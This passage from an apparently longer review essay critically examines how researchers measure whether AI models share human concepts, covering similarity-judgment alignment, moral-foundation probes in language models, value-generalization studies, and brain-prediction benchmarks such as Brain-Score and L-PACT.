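If a model has not learned from people's similarity judgments, a high odd-one-out score suggests that it came to relate objects as people do for some other reason. If researchers have trained it on people's odd-one-out answers, a high score mainly shows that the training worked.

The best reply is that the training also improves results on other tests, so the models must have learned something more general than the answers to one test. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) fitted linear transformations to people's answers on THINGS, and these also improved agreement with two arrangement datasets that used different pictures, people and instructions. The AligNet study repeated this with newer models. For one model trained on pictures and captions, a linear transformation raised the correlation with people's arrangements of 118 pictures from 0.28 to 0.74, and full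 AligNet training raised it to 0.75. The AligNet models were also less certain about triplets that people took longer to answer, although they had not been trained on response times. For triplets from three different categories, the correlation between model uncertainty and response time rose from below 0.2 to roughly 0.4 or 0.5.

A linear transformation is so flexible that very different models can fit people's answers well. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the best-fitting model is the one that produced the answers. They fitted 20 vision models to the THINGS answers, then used one of them to generate artificial answers with as much random variation as people's. When they fitted all 20 models to these artificial answers from scratch, the model that had generated them fit best less than half the time with 100,000 triplets, and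 less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. The models that the transformation had changed most were especially hard to identify.

A good fit after a linear transformation shows that a model contains the information needed to predict people's judgments, but not that the model itself organises objects as people do. Without the transformation, models are easier to tell apart but predict people's answers much less accurately. AligNet avoids part of this problem because it changes the student models' own weights, so the human-like structure is in the models themselves. AligNet also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 cases when researchers trained simple classifiers on the students' representations with one example of each category. But the researchers chose how those classifiers would use the representations, so this result doesn't show that a model would rely on the same structure when it acts.

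All of this evidence is about pictures of objects, which rarely show what makes an action right or wrong. A photograph of someone handing over money could show a gift, a debt repayment or a bribe. Even for objects, AligNet's benefits were uneven. It improved agreement with people's ratings of how similar different animals or cars are, but made little difference for fruit, furniture and vegetables, perhaps because THINGS has fewer examples of them. These uneven results give little reason to assume that the benefits extend to moral concepts such as betrayal. Researchers would have to collect people's judgments about betrayal itself and keep some of them out of training to use as an independent test.

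## Tests on moral and other value concepts

People's judgments about actions bear more directly on values than their judgments about photographs of objects. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, asked whether a system that judges similarity as people do also learns their values faster and does less harm while learning. In their example, a robot assistant's owner penalises it for stealing candy. The owner wants the robot to avoid other harmful actions without trying each one first. Whether the robot does so depends on which actions it treats as similar to stealing candy.

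### Why errors should grow as alignment falls

The researchers gave a simple learning program a fixed table, called a kernel, of how similar each action is to every other. The program could not change the table. It could only learn scores for some actions from feedback and extend them to new actions according to their similarity. Its predicted score for a new action is

ŷ = K\*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y lists the scores of the actions it has already had feedback on, K holds the similarities among those actions, and K\* holds their similarities to the new action.

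The formula is easier to follow with only two known actions. Suppose each action has a similarity of 1 to itself, the known actions have a similarity of r to each other, and both have a similarity of s to the new action. Then

ŷ = s(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + r)

Suppose people rate stealing a coin from a shopkeeper 40 points below neutral and refusing to pay a taxi driver 20 points below. If r and s are both 0.5, the predicted score for keeping a lost wallet is 20 points below neutral. If a program's value for s is 0.2 instead, it predicts 8 points below, an error of 12 points. If its s is correct but its r is 0.2, it predicts 25 points below, an error of only 5 points. Wynn and colleagues show more generally that, under some simplifying assumptions, the error grows as the program's similarities move away from the human ones, and that mistakes about how new actions relate to familiar ones increase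 it the most.

They also connect the error to the alignment score. If the two tables have a correlation of ρ, and their entries are random numbers with the same spread σ, the typical gap between matching entries is

σ√(2(1 − ρ))

Raising ρ from 0 to 0.4 shrinks this gap by only about 23%, so a moderate alignment score still leaves large disagreements about particular pairs.

The derivation compares the program's prediction with the prediction from the human table, not with what people think of the new action. Even a perfectly aligned program could therefore be wrong if people's similarity judgments predict their values poorly.

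Wynn and colleagues had teaching in mind, but the same algebra applies when a person judges a model. Suppose someone sees a model avoid several actions and guesses what else it will avoid. If the person relies on how similar the actions seem to humans, while the model generalizes from its own similarities, the gap between the guess and the model's behaviour is this same error.

### Fifty actions and ten qualities

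The researchers first tested the prediction in more than 2,300 simulated runs with invented moral scores. The more they corrupted the similarity table, the worse the program did, and past a certain point it did worse than a program with no table. However, they had built the uncorrupted table from the moral scores, so it already contained the answers.

The main experiment used human judgments instead. The researchers adapted 50 short actions from the justice category of ETHICS, a dataset of moral scenarios. One group of 200 people rated how similar the actions in each of the 1,225 pairs were, with more than 20 ratings per pair. Another 200 people rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, with 20 people for each quality.

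The programs' similarity tables came from 20 language models. Sixteen were embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers, and four were versions of GPT, which the researchers asked how related two actions were. The researchers used RSA with Spearman correlation to measure each model's alignment with people. Scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

Each program spent 1,000 rounds learning about 25 of the actions. In each round it chose one of ten actions and received the human rating, plus a little noise, as its reward. After those rounds, it chose among the other 25 actions without further feedback. A choice counted as bad if people had rated the action below 50. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each language model. The table shows how alignment correlated with the results.

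| Quality | Average score, new actions | Bad choices, new actions | Bad choices while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | −0.69 | 0.14 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | −0.51 | 0.22 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | −0.56 | 0.10 |
| Social status | 0.55 | −0.66 | −0.19 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | −0.56 | 0.13 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | −0.58 | −0.20 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | −0.29 | −0.12 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | −0.34 | −0.18 |
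| Enjoyability | 0.23 | −0.22 | −0.15 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | 0.22 | −0.17 |

For nine of the ten qualities, programs with more human-like tables chose better among new actions and made fewer bad choices. As the theory predicts, the similarities between familiar and new actions mattered most. For morality, alignment measured only on those pairs had a correlation of 0.77 with the average score, compared with 0.50 for alignment measured only among the familiar actions.

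While learning about morality, compassion, integrity or loyalty, the better-aligned programs made slightly more bad choices. Wynn and colleagues found that these choices were mostly rated just below 50, and that the same programs made far fewer choices rated near 0. A count of bad choices is therefore a crude measure of harm.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears. Nearly all the correlations, including some as small as 0.13, have reported p-values below 0.0001. With only 20 similarity tables, a correlation that small could have such a low p-value only if the calculation counted repeated runs with the same table as separate evidence. Better language models might also have more human-like tables but perform better for some unrelated reason. The researchers partly addressed this objection in a further experiment by gradually blending the human table into each model's own table,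 which improved every model's performance.

### Difficulty and text length

Wynn and colleagues report that difficulty was the exception, because better-aligned programs made fewer bad choices while learning about it but did not do significantly better on new actions. They suspect that an action's difficulty depends on the person, so the average rating doesn't reflect a shared view.

They also ran a control experiment to check whether the human table was simply better for every purpose. They replaced the moral ratings with a trivial reward, the number of characters in the action's description, and built a second similarity table from those lengths. The results table shows average scores out of 100.

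| Similarity table | Reward | While learning | New actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Morality | 80.0 | 71.3 |
| Length | Morality | 44.1 | 51.6 |
| Human | Length | 70.2 | 48.3 |
| Length | Length | 80.4 | 44.3 |

While the program was learning, each table worked better than the other for its own reward. With new actions, the human table did better even when the reward was length. The researchers attribute this to a few unlucky splits of the actions into familiar and new ones, but the control still gives a clear result only for the learning phase.

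The control also raises a doubt about their explanation for difficulty. The program scored 66 on difficulty for new actions with the human table and 43 with the length table, so people's similarity judgments do seem to contain some information about difficulty. Perhaps the better-aligned language models match people on the features that most affect similarity, and those features have little to do with difficulty. If so, this would be a real case of the problem in the four-action example, where a model scored well overall but lacked the one feature that mattered.

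### How far the result extends

The programs in this experiment are much simpler than a language model, which can change its representations as it learns. When the researchers had nine chat models play the same game in words, most made less than one bad choice on average. Alignment correlated only weakly with their average reward (0.10) and their bad choices (−0.16). These models had already learned a great deal about what people approve of, so human-like similarities had little left to improve. The game therefore could not show whether human-like similarities would matter when a model's training had not already covered the answer.

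The actions are also a narrow sample. They all come from one category of one dataset, and none involves serious violence. Many concern unreasonable demands, such as asking for hot dogs at a Mexican restaurant.

All the raters were English speakers in the United States, so the results may not hold for speakers of other languages. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models on moral dilemmas in six languages and compared the models' answers with the judgments of native speakers of each language. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The models' weaker skills in Arabic and Hindi may explain part of the gap. But someone who checked a model only against American raters would overestimate how well its judgments matched those of Hindi speakers.

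### Moral Foundations Theory as a yardstick

To study how a model relates one moral concept to another, researchers need a list of moral concepts and a prediction about how they fit together, since overall similarity between actions does not show those relationships. Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed, offers both. It lists five basic moral concerns, or foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Its supporters later added liberty.

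Moral foundations theory predicts that the foundations form two groups. Care, fairness and liberty are "individualizing" because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" because they hold groups together. A model that followed this pattern would represent care as closer to fairness than to authority.

Psychologists disagree about how well the theory describes people. Supporters of a rival account, the Theory of Dyadic Morality, argue that moral judgments are based largely on perceived harm. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reviews the human evidence and places it between the two accounts. Studies often find several moral dimensions, but these are correlated, and brain scans show overlapping but distinguishable patterns of activity. The two groups the theory predicts also do not appear consistently across cultures, so a model that lacks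 them may still relate moral concepts as some people do.

### Two studies of moral foundations

*Tracing Moral Foundations* studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each moral foundation, the researchers collected about 200 short scenarios, some from an existing set and the rest written by a language model. To get a direction for the foundation, they averaged a model's activations over these scenarios and subtracted the average for scenarios about social norms, such as breaches of etiquette.

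They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In all seven models without instruction tuning, posts about a foundation tended to lie further along its direction than posts without moral content. The effect was modest. Even in the best of these models, a random post about a foundation lay further along than a random post without moral content only about 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers also chose the best layer for each foundation, which tends to raise the scores.

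The effect of further training on the directions depended on the model. Instruction tuning made care easier to separate in one Llama model but made all five foundations harder to separate in one Qwen model. Test results for one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, steering harder along the foundation's direction raised the matching questionnaire score almost linearly. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the researchers searched every layer for a good response, and a small enough push in almost any direction changes a score almost linearly. Stronger evidence comes from a different questionnaire about values, where pushing the models from authority towards care shifted scores the way psychologists would predict in 64 of 84 cases (76%). Answers to a question about political views shifted as predicted in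 only 4 of the 14 models.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied three smaller models from the OLMo family and trained a linear probe for each of the six foundations. Each probe learned from 32 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. Each probe's weights give a direction, and the cosine between two directions shows how closely they are related. The cosines would be close to 1 if all six probes had found one general signal for morality, and close to 0 if the six concepts were unrelated.

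The average cosine was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and topic. The foundations therefore seem to be distinct but to have something in common. Part of what they share might be emotion, because moral sentences tend to be emotional and Reblitz-Richardson did not test a matching set of emotional concepts.

When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral concepts with one common set of neutral sentences, instead of pairing each example with its own neutral sentence, the average cosine rose to 0.53. Researchers who build probes this way could easily conclude that the concepts have something in common when the similarity comes from the shared neutral sentences.

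### Why the two studies seem to disagree

*Tracing Moral Foundations* concludes that models organise moral concepts in line with human perception, while Reblitz-Richardson finds no evidence of the two groups that moral foundations theory predicts. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the papers' different criteria for a match.

| | *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* | Reblitz-Richardson |
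|---|---|---|
| Models | 14, from several developers | 3, from one developer |
| Examples per foundation | About 200 scenarios | 32 pairs of sentences |
| Main evidence | Directions separate posts as human labels do | Directions are distinct but related |
| Predicted grouping | Not found | Not found |

Agreement with human labels shows only that a model draws a distinction. The two studies largely agree that models do not relate these distinctions to each other as the theory predicts. An appendix to *Tracing Moral Foundations* compares every pair of foundations and does not find the predicted groups either. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models. Sanctity was distinct from the other foundations in 12, and loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart in all 14. Someone trying to measure such a model's attitude to loyalty might therefore be measuring its attitude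 to authority.

Reblitz-Richardson's results are partly similar. In a middle layer of the smallest model, loyalty and authority were the closest pair, and fairness was slightly closer to authority (0.29) than to care (0.26). The studies differ over sanctity, which Reblitz-Richardson found grouped with care in 10 of that model's 16 layers. The two papers used different models, examples and measures of distance, so it is hard to say which explains the difference.

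Reblitz-Richardson's statistical test could not have confirmed the predicted groups even if they had been there. The test compares the predicted split with every other way of dividing six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten:

½ × 6! / (3! × 3!) = 10

Even if the predicted split fitted best, the p-value would be 1/10, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the experiment could not have produced a significant result.

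The size of the effect is more informative than the test. In the same middle layer, the average cosine is 0.265 for foundations in the same predicted group and 0.260 for foundations in different groups. The predicted split never ranked higher than fourth of the ten in that model. These results show no sign of the two groups, although with so few training sentences the directions are noisy and could hide a small effect. *Tracing Moral Foundations* adds evidence because its pattern recurs across more models. But those 14 models are seven pairs, and the two models in each pair differ only in their later training, so they don't count as 14 independent results.

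The two studies also differ greatly in how clearly models appear to represent each foundation. Reblitz-Richardson's probes were almost perfectly accurate, while the directions in *Tracing Moral Foundations* did only modestly better than chance. The test material probably explains much of this difference. Reblitz-Richardson tested each probe on eight pairs of sentences from the same source as its training data, and getting all 16 sentences right is consistent with a true accuracy of only 79%. *Tracing Moral Foundations* used Reddit posts, which are longer, messier and harder to label.

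A related check shows how much a direction can depend on its examples. Reblitz-Richardson built new directions from 30 scenarios that other researchers had written and validated, and compared them with the directions from the original sentences. For each foundation, the cosine between the old and new directions was only 0.07 to 0.21. Noise from using just five scenarios per foundation would lower these numbers considerably, but anyone who labels a direction "care" should still check that different examples lead to the same direction.

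Value judgments often involve conflicts between two moral concerns, as when a nurse breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on 15 kinds of dilemma, one for each pair of moral foundations. The directions for the two foundations in conflict accounted for only about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. Some of the remainder probably reflects writing style, because the dilemmas read like stories and the original sentences did not. But if the rest reflects the conflict itself, knowing the model's separate concepts of care and authority would reveal little about how it represents a choice between them.

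### Predicting what else changes when a model learns a value

Developers usually describe in words the values they want a model to have, and readers may assume that a model with one value will also have others with similar meanings. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this assumption in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, trained models on one value at a time, and measured how the training affected the others.

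They trained four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters in two ways, by showing them responses that followed a value and by showing them pairs of responses in which one followed it better. To measure the effects, they used 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a model followed value v₂ in a fraction a of the relevant cases before training on v₁, and in a fraction a′ afterwards, the effect of v₁ on v₂ is

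G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if a′ is at least a

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / a if a′ is less than a

A rise from 60% to 80% gives an effect of 0.5, because it closes half the gap to 100%. A fall from 60% to 30% gives −0.5.

The researchers then tried to predict these effects from how similar the values were before training. One method compared the values' written descriptions using an embedding model, and its similarities had a correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. The best methods used the model's activations from before training and reached a correlation of 0.45. For example, the researchers found a direction for each value from responses that supported or opposed it, and compared these directions.

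No similarity score could have predicted the effects perfectly, because similarity is the same in both directions and the effects might not be. For example, training on honesty might affect kindness more than the reverse. The researchers estimate that this limits the correlation to about 0.89. Even so, a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Activation-based similarity also helped predict how firmly models held to the values they were trained on. Liu and colleagues trained 64 versions of one model, each on a different set of six values, then inserted a message that went against those values into the conversation as though the model had written it. Models trained on values with similar activations were more likely to return to those values, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation for similarity between the values' descriptions was 0.12, which was not statistically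 significant.

These results are a reason not to judge a model's values by their names. Someone who knows that a developer trained a model to be compassionate may still know little about what else the training changed. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories, which few people would guess from the word "empathetic".

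However, the correlation of 0.05 measures how well an embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, predicts the effects of training, and people might do much better. Wynn and colleagues compared 20 models with people, including this one, and its similarity ratings for their 50 actions had a correlation of only 0.20 with the human ratings. Descriptions of values are a different kind of text, but this weak correlation is a good reason not to treat the embedding model as a substitute for human judgment.

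The descriptions also seem to be part of the problem. The same embedding model made substantially better predictions with examples of responses that supported or opposed each value, though still worse than the best activation-based ones. People who want to understand what a model has learned may therefore do better to read examples of its behaviour than a list of its values.

Tables of how similar the values were to each other, computed from each model's activations, also matched closely across models, with an average correlation of 0.84, though people might relate the values differently.

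The researchers compared three ways of grouping values, scoring each by how well it put together values whose training had similar effects. Groups based on activations scored 2.61 standard deviations above random groupings, groups that drew on psychologists' theories of human values scored 1.62, and groups from an earlier study that clustered embeddings of written descriptions scored 0.95. Human categories may therefore capture something about how models generalise that the embeddings of descriptions miss. A more direct test would be to show people two values, with and without examples, and ask whether training a model on one would make it follow the other more or less often.

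## Comparing models with brain recordings

Ratings and odd-one-out choices capture only what people report. Neuroscientists also compare models with brains by recording brain activity and testing how well a model's activations predict it. They call the score neural predictivity, and often treat a high score as evidence that the model represents things as the brain does. If it does, it might also share people's concepts. But very different models can get the same score, and few if any of the recordings come from people making value judgments.

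### How Brain-Score works

The best-known benchmark is Brain-Score, a public platform that ranks models by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, describe how it compares vision models with monkeys:

1. Show monkeys 2,560 images, each with one object on a natural background, for a tenth of a second each. Record the responses at 88 sites in visual area V4 and 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later area that is important for recognising objects.
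2. Show the model the same images and record the activations in one layer.
3. Using 90% of the images, fit a regression that predicts the response at each site from a weighted sum of the activations.
4. Predict the responses to the other 10% and correlate the predictions with the real responses. Repeat this ten times, holding out different images each time.
5. Take the median correlation across sites.
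6. Repeat for the other layers and report the best one.

The current version for IT uses 3,200 images and also corrects for noise. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, give the formula as

score = (1/c) · (1/10) · Σ_f median_j r(j, f)

where r(j, f) is the correlation for site j in round f, and c is the noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation that noisy recordings allow.

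A high score means that a weighted sum of the model's activations comes close to the recorded responses. As with a probe, researchers fit the weights by regression, and the model may never combine its activations that way. Searching for the best layer can also inflate the score, as the earlier simulations with random models showed.

The regression can give zero weight to any unit that doesn't help predict the neurons, so a model could have thousands of units with no counterpart in the brain and still score perfectly. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) also runs the regression in reverse, predicting each of the model's units from the neurons. It calls the 20% of units that the neurons predict worst "unique units". These might carry distinctions that brains don't make, or the electrodes may have missed the neurons that make them.

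### Correcting for noise

A neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same image, and no model can predict the random part. If researchers average the responses to n presentations, the noise ceiling is

c = √(σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_η²/n))

Here σ_s² is the variance of the part of the response that repeats, and σ_η² is the variance of the noise in one presentation. If the two are equal, the ceiling is 0.89 with four presentations and 0.99 with 40.

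Researchers can't observe these variances directly, so they compare repeated presentations. Huang and colleagues give the ceiling for the IT benchmark as 0.82 and describe it as the correlation between two halves of the recordings. If so, it is too low, because both halves are noisy and a perfect model would correlate better with the average of all the presentations. The standard correction, which Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, would raise it to

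√(2 × 0.82 / (1 + 0.82)) ≈ 0.95

A raw correlation of 0.60 becomes 0.73 with the lower ceiling and 0.63 with the higher one. The choice of ceiling changes how close the best model seems to be to the brain, but not how models rank on one dataset.

Maier and colleagues show that even the corrected estimate of the ceiling is too low if the brain's response changes between presentations, for example because an image has become familiar. The problem is worse when the repeated recordings come from different people. A ceiling that is too low makes every model look better than it is. When researchers know only that the true ceiling is at least some value, they recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the corrected one, 0.60 to 0.63 in this example.

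### Object recognition and brain prediction

In the 2010s, networks that were better at recognising objects were also better at predicting neural responses in IT. An early Brain-Score study found a correlation of 0.92 between accuracy on ImageNet and how well a network predicted those responses. This suggested that a network trained only to recognise objects would come to represent them as primates do.

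The correlation was already weaker among the best networks of the time. In 2019, Kubilius and colleagues noted that newer, deeper networks were no longer more brain-like, although they were much more accurate on ImageNet. They built CORnet-S, a much shallower recurrent network with four areas modelled on the visual cortex, and it ranked first on Brain-Score.

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that the trend had reversed. They tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys, and the networks that did better on ImageNet tended to predict IT worse. The recordings covered only 14 images per monkey, and the neurons came from areas that respond strongly to faces. But the same pattern appeared in three other sets of IT recordings on the Brain-Score website.

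These recordings also helped explain the reversal. The monkeys saw each image in many positions, so the researchers could map which parts made the neurons respond. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that usually appear near faces. In the most accurate networks, the units that best fitted the neurons responded strongly to the background. These networks seem to have learned features that help classify photographs but that monkeys' brains do not use in the same way.

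Linsley and colleagues then trained six networks with an extra penalty whenever the parts of an image that most affected the network's answer differed from the parts that people rely on. These networks predicted IT significantly better than any of the others. The problem therefore seems to lie more in the networks' training than in their architecture.

A larger study, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), tested more than 600 vision models on eight sets of brain recordings from monkeys and people. More training data and computing power improved the predictions at first, but the scores gradually leveled off. Architectures whose scores differed a lot after a little training ended up with similar scores.

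The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Gokce and colleagues compared models by how much training they had, while Linsley and colleagues compared them by how accurate they were. Gokce and colleagues also fitted curves that can level off but not fall, so their fits could not have shown a decline. Neither study supports the old expectation that more capable vision models will keep becoming more brain-like.

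In the larger study, using more brain data to fit the regression raised the scores most. The same model can therefore look more or less brain-like depending on how long the researchers recorded, so it makes little sense to compare scores across datasets of different sizes.

### The case for taking the scores seriously

There are good reasons to think neural predictivity measures something real. The regression is tested on images that were not used to fit it. Teaching networks which parts of an image people rely on also improved their predictions of monkeys' neurons, although the training involved no brain data. When Gokce and colleagues trained models partly on brain recordings, the improvement carried over to other datasets and recording methods, so the models had not just learned the quirks of one scanner.

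The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that made language models worse at predicting brain activity. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) used three small models, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, and functional MRI recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio show. They trained each model further, aiming to keep it good at predicting words while removing whatever information a linear readout could use to predict the recordings.

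For comparison, they gave other copies of the models the same training but shuffled the brain images so they no longer matched the text. They kept only the pairs in which both copies predicted words about equally well but the copy trained with matching images predicted brain activity significantly worse. They then trained probes on each model's representations for more than 200 language tasks, such as working out which words refer to the same person.

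Overall, the models that had lost the brain-related information did significantly worse on the language tasks. The result was clear for BERT and Llama. GPT-2's results narrowly missed significance with the *Harry Potter* recordings (p = 0.055) and were inconsistent with the radio stories, where the training had removed less of the information. Average scores were also lower in each of the five areas of language tested, including grammar and meaning, but none of those differences was significant on its own.

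Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the recordings more accurately. These models did better on the language tasks than the models trained on shuffled recordings, and in most settings they also did better than the original models.

The experiment is good evidence that the information a model shares with the brain overlaps with information about language, but weaker evidence that being brain-like matters in itself. Brain activity during reading depends on the meaning and grammar of the text, so removing everything that predicts it also removes some of the meaning and grammar. The shuffled recordings had no real connection to the text, so removing what predicted them would take much less of this information from the comparison models. A stricter control would remove an equally rich description of the text that was unrelated to brains. If those models lost as much ability, the loss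 could be explained by the removal of language information, whether or not it was linked to the brain.

### Changing the score without changing the behaviour

Some later experiments tested what researchers can conclude from a high score. Huang and colleagues asked how far the score could move while a network's behaviour stayed almost the same. They changed the weights of trained image classifiers in small steps that raised or lowered the networks' ability to predict IT but barely affected their output. The altered networks still gave the same top answer for at least 94% of images.

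One of the networks was at the top of Brain-Score's neural leaderboard. Its IT score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719 on the images and recording sites that the researchers had used to guide the changes. That range of 0.101 was wider than the range across seven different architectures, which was 0.074. On new images and new sites, the network's range was 0.039, about half the range across architectures. A second, smaller network scored between 0.546 and 0.627 on new images.

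A lead of a few hundredths on the leaderboard is therefore little reason to think that one architecture is more brain-like than another. This fits the earlier tests with a known true network, in which regression sometimes gave the wrong design the highest score. A developer could also raise a model's score without changing what the model does, and would have a reason to if regulators or customers treated the score as a sign of human-like concepts.

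### The NeuroAI Turing Test

A noise ceiling compares a model with a perfect prediction of one brain, which even another brain could not achieve because individuals differ. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes using other brains as the standard. To pass its test, a model must behave like a person or animal, and its internal representations must resemble a brain's as closely as one brain's resemble another's.

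For the internal part, researchers choose a measure of distance, such as how badly one system predicts another. They calculate the distance from each brain to every other brain and from the model to each brain. The model passes if its distances are not systematically larger than those between brains and a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets.

According to Feather and colleagues, the best models are already close to this standard on some data, reaching about 90% of the agreement between brains for monkey IT and for brain scans of people looking at natural images. They fall far short for an area of the monkey frontal cortex and for people's responses to sound. Scores are highest for object recognition, which researchers have worked on longest, so they are not a good guide to how models would do on concepts like fairness.

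Whether a model passes also depends on the number of animals. With two monkeys, there are two distances between brains (one for predicting each monkey from the other) and two between the model and a brain. There are only six ways to assign these four distances to the two groups, two in each, so a permutation test could never give a p-value below 1/6, and even a very poor model would show no significant difference. The model could still fail the second condition, but that result would depend on two noisy averages. More animals would make the test harder to pass, but many monkey studies have only two or three.

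### Patterns across brain regions

In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) applied the NeuroAI Turing Test to 47 vision models and functional MRI recordings of ten people watching three-second videos. With regression, the best models agreed with a human brain at least as well as two human brains agreed with each other in almost every visual region. The test was harder to pass with RSA. With both methods, models with very different designs and training had scores too close to tell apart.

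The researchers therefore added a second test. Each region of the visual cortex resembles some regions more than others. The first visual area, V1, detects simple features such as edges, so it should resemble its neighbour V2 more than later areas that respond to whole objects or motion. A good model of V1 should have the same pattern of similarities to the other regions.

The numbers in this table are invented. The first row shows how similar V1 in one person's brain is to four regions in another person's brain. Suppose two models each have a layer that matches V1 equally well.

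| | V1 | V2 | V4 | Motion area | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another brain's V1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – |
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.00 |

Both models score 0.8 on V1, so they would tie on an ordinary benchmark. But Model B matches every region about equally well, which suggests that its layer contains a general mixture of visual features rather than features specific to V1.

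In the real data, the patterns were very consistent across people, and every model fell short of them. The V-JEPA 2 video models had the highest ordinary scores overall but did poorly on this test for most regions. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a model can be useful for predicting brain activity without being a good model of how the brain works.

Some of the gap between models and brains may come from the scanner, because functional MRI blurs activity between neighbouring regions. Two brains recorded in the same way share this blurring, while a model has none. Blurring would not explain the more useful finding, that models with equal ordinary scores differed so much from each other. This test also comes closer to checking the second requirement for basing a value judgment on a model's concept, that the model relates distinctions to each other as people do, although it relates brain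 regions to each other rather than concepts.

### Which parts of a response a model predicts

Two models can also predict a brain region's response equally well overall but get different parts of it right. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) looked for these differences in functional MRI recordings of eight people who saw the same 515 photographs several times.

They first divided the recordings of each region into two halves and used one half to predict the other. This identified the patterns of activity that reliably recur when the person sees the same photograph. They treated each pattern as a direction u and gave it a weight ω according to how consistently it recurred. They then predicted the region's activity from a model or from another person's brain, and measured how much of each direction the prediction covered:

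coverage of u = ‖Qᵀu‖²

The columns of Q are perpendicular directions that together span every pattern the prediction can produce. Coverage of a given direction is 1 if the prediction can reproduce it completely and 0 if it cannot reproduce it at all. The result is the average coverage, weighted by ω. If one direction has a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, a model that fully covers the first but not the second at all gets 0.9.

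The researchers compared trained networks with networks of the same design that still had their random starting weights. In 29 cases, the trained and untrained versions predicted brain activity about equally well, with correlations within 0.01 of each other. In 23 of these, their coverage differed by more than it usually did between two human brains that predicted equally well. The trained network had better coverage in 21 of those 23.

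An untrained network has not learned any concepts, so a score that cannot separate it from a trained one is weak evidence of shared concepts. These ties came from early and intermediate visual areas, where edges and textures matter a lot, and even random weights can pick up some of those features. Scores for later areas might separate the two more clearly.

A model could miss a direction with little weight and still score almost as well on the new measure, as happened with CKA in the four-action example. On average, the three directions with the most weight accounted for 88.6% of the total. The directions are also unlabeled, so Nakamura and colleagues can show that a model misses part of a brain's response, but not what that part represents.

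### Language models and L-PACT

Language raises a further problem, because speech and stories have strong patterns over time. Brain activity also changes gradually, so almost any signal that changes at a similar pace may seem to predict it. Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, developed a set of tests called L-PACT to rule out such explanations. To pass, a comparison between a language model and a set of brain recordings has to meet four main conditions:

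- The model predicts new recordings better than simple features of the text and better than a series of controls.
- It has the same pattern of similarities across brain areas as another brain does.
- Removing one kind of information from the model, such as how surprising each word is, harms the matching predictions more than others.
- The model comes close enough to the agreement between brain recordings.

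Jia used demanding controls. One shifted the model's activations in time so that they no longer lined up with the words. Another replaced them with random numbers that changed just as gradually. If the shifted activations or the random numbers predict the brain recordings as well as the original activations do, the prediction does not depend on what the model represents about each word.

None of the 146 final comparisons passed. Looser rules would have found many apparent successes.

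| Looser rule | Comparisons that pass | Comparisons that pass L-PACT's version |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the recordings is above zero | 35 of 414 | 0 |
| Predicts better than simple features | 196 of 414 | 0 |
| Pattern across brain areas is similar to a brain's | 1,224 of 2,304 | 0 |
| Removing information harms the prediction | 2,710 of 4,320 | 0 |

A test that nothing passes might be broken, so Jia also ran positive controls, which are cases that should pass. L-PACT detected an artificial signal added to simulated data and the timing of words in real recordings. In one dataset, recordings from one session passed the test of patterns across brain areas when Jia used them in place of the model. The same check failed in another dataset, where the recordings came from different people.

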